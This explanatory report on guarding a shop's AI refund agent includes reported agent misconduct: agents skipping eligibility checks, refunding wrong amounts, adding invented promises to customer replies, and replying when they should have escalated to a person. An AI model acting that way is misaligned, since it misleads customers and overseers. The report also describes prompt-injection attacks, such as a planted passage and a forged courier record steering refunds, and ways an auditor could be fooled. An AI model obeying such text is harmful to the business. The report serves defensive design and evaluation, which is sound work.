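He et al. exclude cases in which the user authorises outside text to fully determine an action, such as telling an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. Tarn Lamps has done something similar by relying solely on the customer's word about whether a lamp arrived broken. A secure design can prevent the rest of the email from affecting the decision, but it can't guarantee that the customer's claim is true.

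These designs would leave the manager mainly with claims that only the customer can make and exceptions that the program doesn't cover, because they can take every other fact from the shop's records.

### Auditing a pending refund

A shop that wants to keep its flexible agent can instead add an auditor for pending tool calls. The one that Liu and colleagues propose, after their test with the third refund, is called Path-Aligned Attribution. It uses a language model to interpret text and ordinary code to check the evidence and reach the verdict:

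1. Code lists the text that the agent has read or written so far. It treats the operator's instructions and the user's task as beyond an attacker's reach, and everything else as possibly tampered with. A model notes what the task asks for and which records it says to use.
2. The model splits the pending call into the elements that determine its effect, such as the payee, the amount, and any claim behind the payment.
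3. For each element, the model looks for the passage that supplied the value and the passage that led the agent to decide on it. It quotes both.
4. Code checks that the quoted words appear where the model says they do. An invented quotation cannot lead to a block.
5. For elements that depend on text an attacker could have reached, the model judges whether the task justified that use, whether the text informed or steered the agent, whether another record contradicts it, and how much it changed the action.
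6. Code blocks the call if a passage had a significant effect that the task did not justify, and the passage either steered the decision without authority or contradicted other evidence. Otherwise the call passes.

It is mainly the fifth step that separates good refunds from bad ones. When Liu and colleagues blocked every action that depended on text an attacker could reach, they also blocked 84 to 100 percent of the acceptable actions.

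For the third refund, the auditor split the call into six elements. The harmful one was the claim that the customer had never received the earlier refund. The planted passage supplied this claim and led the agent to act on it, and code confirmed the quotations. The model found nothing in the task to justify using the passage this way, and judged that the passage had steered the decision. The business's own payment record also contradicted the claim, listing the order as refunded. The auditor blocked the payment and allowed the two refunds that the business owed.

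The café owner's forged courier record would probably fail in the same way, because the order gives a different delivery date. But the auditor can only use text that has already reached the agent. If the agent relied on the attachment and never opened the order, nothing would contradict the forgery. And if the owner lied about cracks within the 30 days, the shop's policy would justify taking his word, so the refund would pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor misses steering text disguised as information when nothing else it receives contradicts it.

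### How well the auditor performs

Liu and colleagues tested their auditor on 3,112 pending actions from attacked runs and the matching ordinary runs. They compared it with other auditors, including ARGUS, which checks whether trusted sources support an action and whether the action stays within the user's task. Recall is the share of attack-advancing actions that an auditor blocks, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. The figures below use Claude Sonnet 5 as the model inside the auditor, and the ranges cover the two agents, Claude Code and Codex.

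| Auditor | Recall, all actions | False blocks, all actions | Recall, tool calls only | False blocks, tool calls only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Path-Aligned Attribution | 86% | 6–8% | 87–88% | 7% |
| ARGUS | 44–47% | 16–33% | 75–78% | 20–48% |

ARGUS does not judge an agent's final messages, so the researchers counted those as passed. A refund is a tool call, so the last two columns give a fairer comparison for a shop. In those columns, ARGUS catches most attacks but also blocks far more actions that are acceptable.

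In the test's commerce tasks, which included refunds, Path-Aligned Attribution caught 79 percent of harmful actions from Claude Code, with a false-block rate of 4 percent, and 90 percent from Codex, with a false-block rate of 5 percent. When the auditor used GPT-5.5 instead, the false-block rate on Claude Code's commerce tasks rose to 31 percent. A merchant that changes the auditor's model could therefore get very different results.

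The researchers ran the auditor on recordings, so they don't know how an agent would have continued after a block. They also did not test attacks aimed at the auditor. Because it has to read the attacker's text, someone who knew how it worked might be able to mislead it too.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 refunds

About a third of the actions in that test advanced an attack. In a real shop the share would be much smaller, so the false-block rate would matter far more.

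Suppose attacks cause 10 of every 10,000 refunds. At 86 percent recall, the auditor catches about 9 of them. At a 6 percent false-block rate, it also blocks about 599 of the 9,990 proper refunds. The share of its alarms that are real is

(0.001 × 0.86) / (0.001 × 0.86 + 0.999 × 0.06) ≈ 1.4%

ARGUS would do worse, raising about 2,000 false alarms to catch 8 attacks, even at its lower false-block rate of 20 percent on tool calls.

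Tarn Lamps gets about 10,000 refund requests in 100 days. If the auditor refused every request it blocked, about six honest customers a day would lose their refunds. The earlier example assumed $5 of harm per wrongful refusal, so these refusals would cost about $3,000 over the 100 days. Stopping nine attacks would save about $430 if each was for $50, or $4,300 if each was for $500. For a shop that mostly sells single lamps, an auditor that worked alone could easily cost more than the attacks it stopped.

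The manager could instead review only the requests that set off alarms. She would read about 608 requests in 100 days, which would take under six hours at 33 seconds each, the median time with the fullest prompt. That is one-sixteenth as many requests as she would read if she reviewed every refund, and the share that were attacks would be about 14 times as high.

Staying attentive would be harder for her than finding the time, because she would see about six alarms a day but a real attack only about once every 12 days. If she still caught 76 percent of the bad requests, as the volunteers with the best approval screen did, she and the auditor would stop six or seven of the ten attacks. They would stop about one if she caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did.

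If she refused proper refunds at the volunteers' rate of 14.2 percent, she would also turn down about 85 of the 599 that the auditor had held. An alarm might make her refuse more, because it could seem like a sign that something is wrong.

The shop can improve these odds by auditing only refunds that are more likely to be bad, such as policy exceptions and second refunds on an order. If attacks caused 1 percent of the refunds the auditor examined, about one alarm in eight would be real. Path-Aligned Attribution also has to quote the suspicious passage and any record that contradicts it, so the alarm could show the manager both.

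### Tracking where information came from

An auditor can work without a language model. Hossain and colleagues turned the recording behind their ledger into a gate. The gate also tracks which files the agent made from others. In their invoice example, it treats report.csv as containing invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file. Before a consequential action, the gate compares this history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation", or "unknown". In the test, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

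The researchers ran two small open models on tasks in email, cloud documents and purchasing.

| Agent | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect, out of 120 | Ordinary runs completed, out of 120 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no gate | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with gate | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, no gate | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B, with gate | 7 | 106 |

In a separate test with 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full gate caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps.

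Tarn Lamps could use the same tracking to enforce its list of facts that customers may supply, because the gate would detect when a delivery date came from an attachment.

The gate depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them, it caught 51 of the 80 violations, and the share of ordinary runs that the agent completed fell to 76.7 percent because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't check. A shop could have this problem if employees sometimes issued refunds by hand in Stripe's dashboard and the gate had no record of them.

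Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. With complete records, only 8 of 240 test actions were unknown. The false alarms would take more of the manager's time. The gate wrongly flagged 5 of 120 acceptable actions. At that rate, it would raise about 400 false alarms in 10,000 refunds.

### Checking the reply or checking the steps

In a cheaper check, a second model reads the customer's request and the agent's final reply, then decides whether the agent handled the case well. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk much like the one at Tarn Lamps. The correct procedure was to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount, and reply.

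Mohammadi wrote a script that always followed the procedure, then made faulty copies of its runs by changing one thing in each. In some copies the agent skipped the eligibility check, and in others it refunded the wrong amount. The set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct version.

A judge given only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of those 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it received the same text in both cases and couldn't tell them apart. It also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. If 5 percent of a shop's cases were faulty, only about 9 percent of this judge's flags would be right.

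Comparing the final payment with the amount owed would catch wrong amounts. It would not catch an agent that skipped the eligibility check on an honest claim, because that customer received the right amount. The shop would still want to know about the skipped check, since the same agent might skip it when the café owner writes.

Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one. The model flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. But 100 correct runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a shop. The true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, or about 360 false alarms in 10,000 refunds.

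A set of eight fixed rules in ordinary code caught every skipped eligibility check and every wrong amount, with no false alarms on the correct runs. The rules missed every case in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy, because none of them required the policy lookup.

None of these checks reliably caught invented promises. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added a false sentence to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled the customer's subscription. The fixed rules did not cover replies. The model that checked every step always caught one of the four invented sentences, an apology with a voucher, but it caught only one of the 42 runs that used the other three. After the Air Canada ruling, a shop has reason to check replies separately against what the agent actually did, but Mohammadi did not test such a check.

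The study used a small open model from 2024, and stronger models may do better. The step checker also checked runs only after they finished, by which time a real refund would already have gone out. A shop could run the checker every night to find an agent that had started skipping steps, or adapt it to run just before payment.

Real mistakes may also differ from the ones a researcher plants. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 cases by itself, and the fixed checks found 13 faulty runs. In all 13, the model should have passed the case to a person because the customer had already received a refund or the order belonged to someone else, but it stopped early and replied to the customer. The step checker flagged only 6 of the 13 runs.
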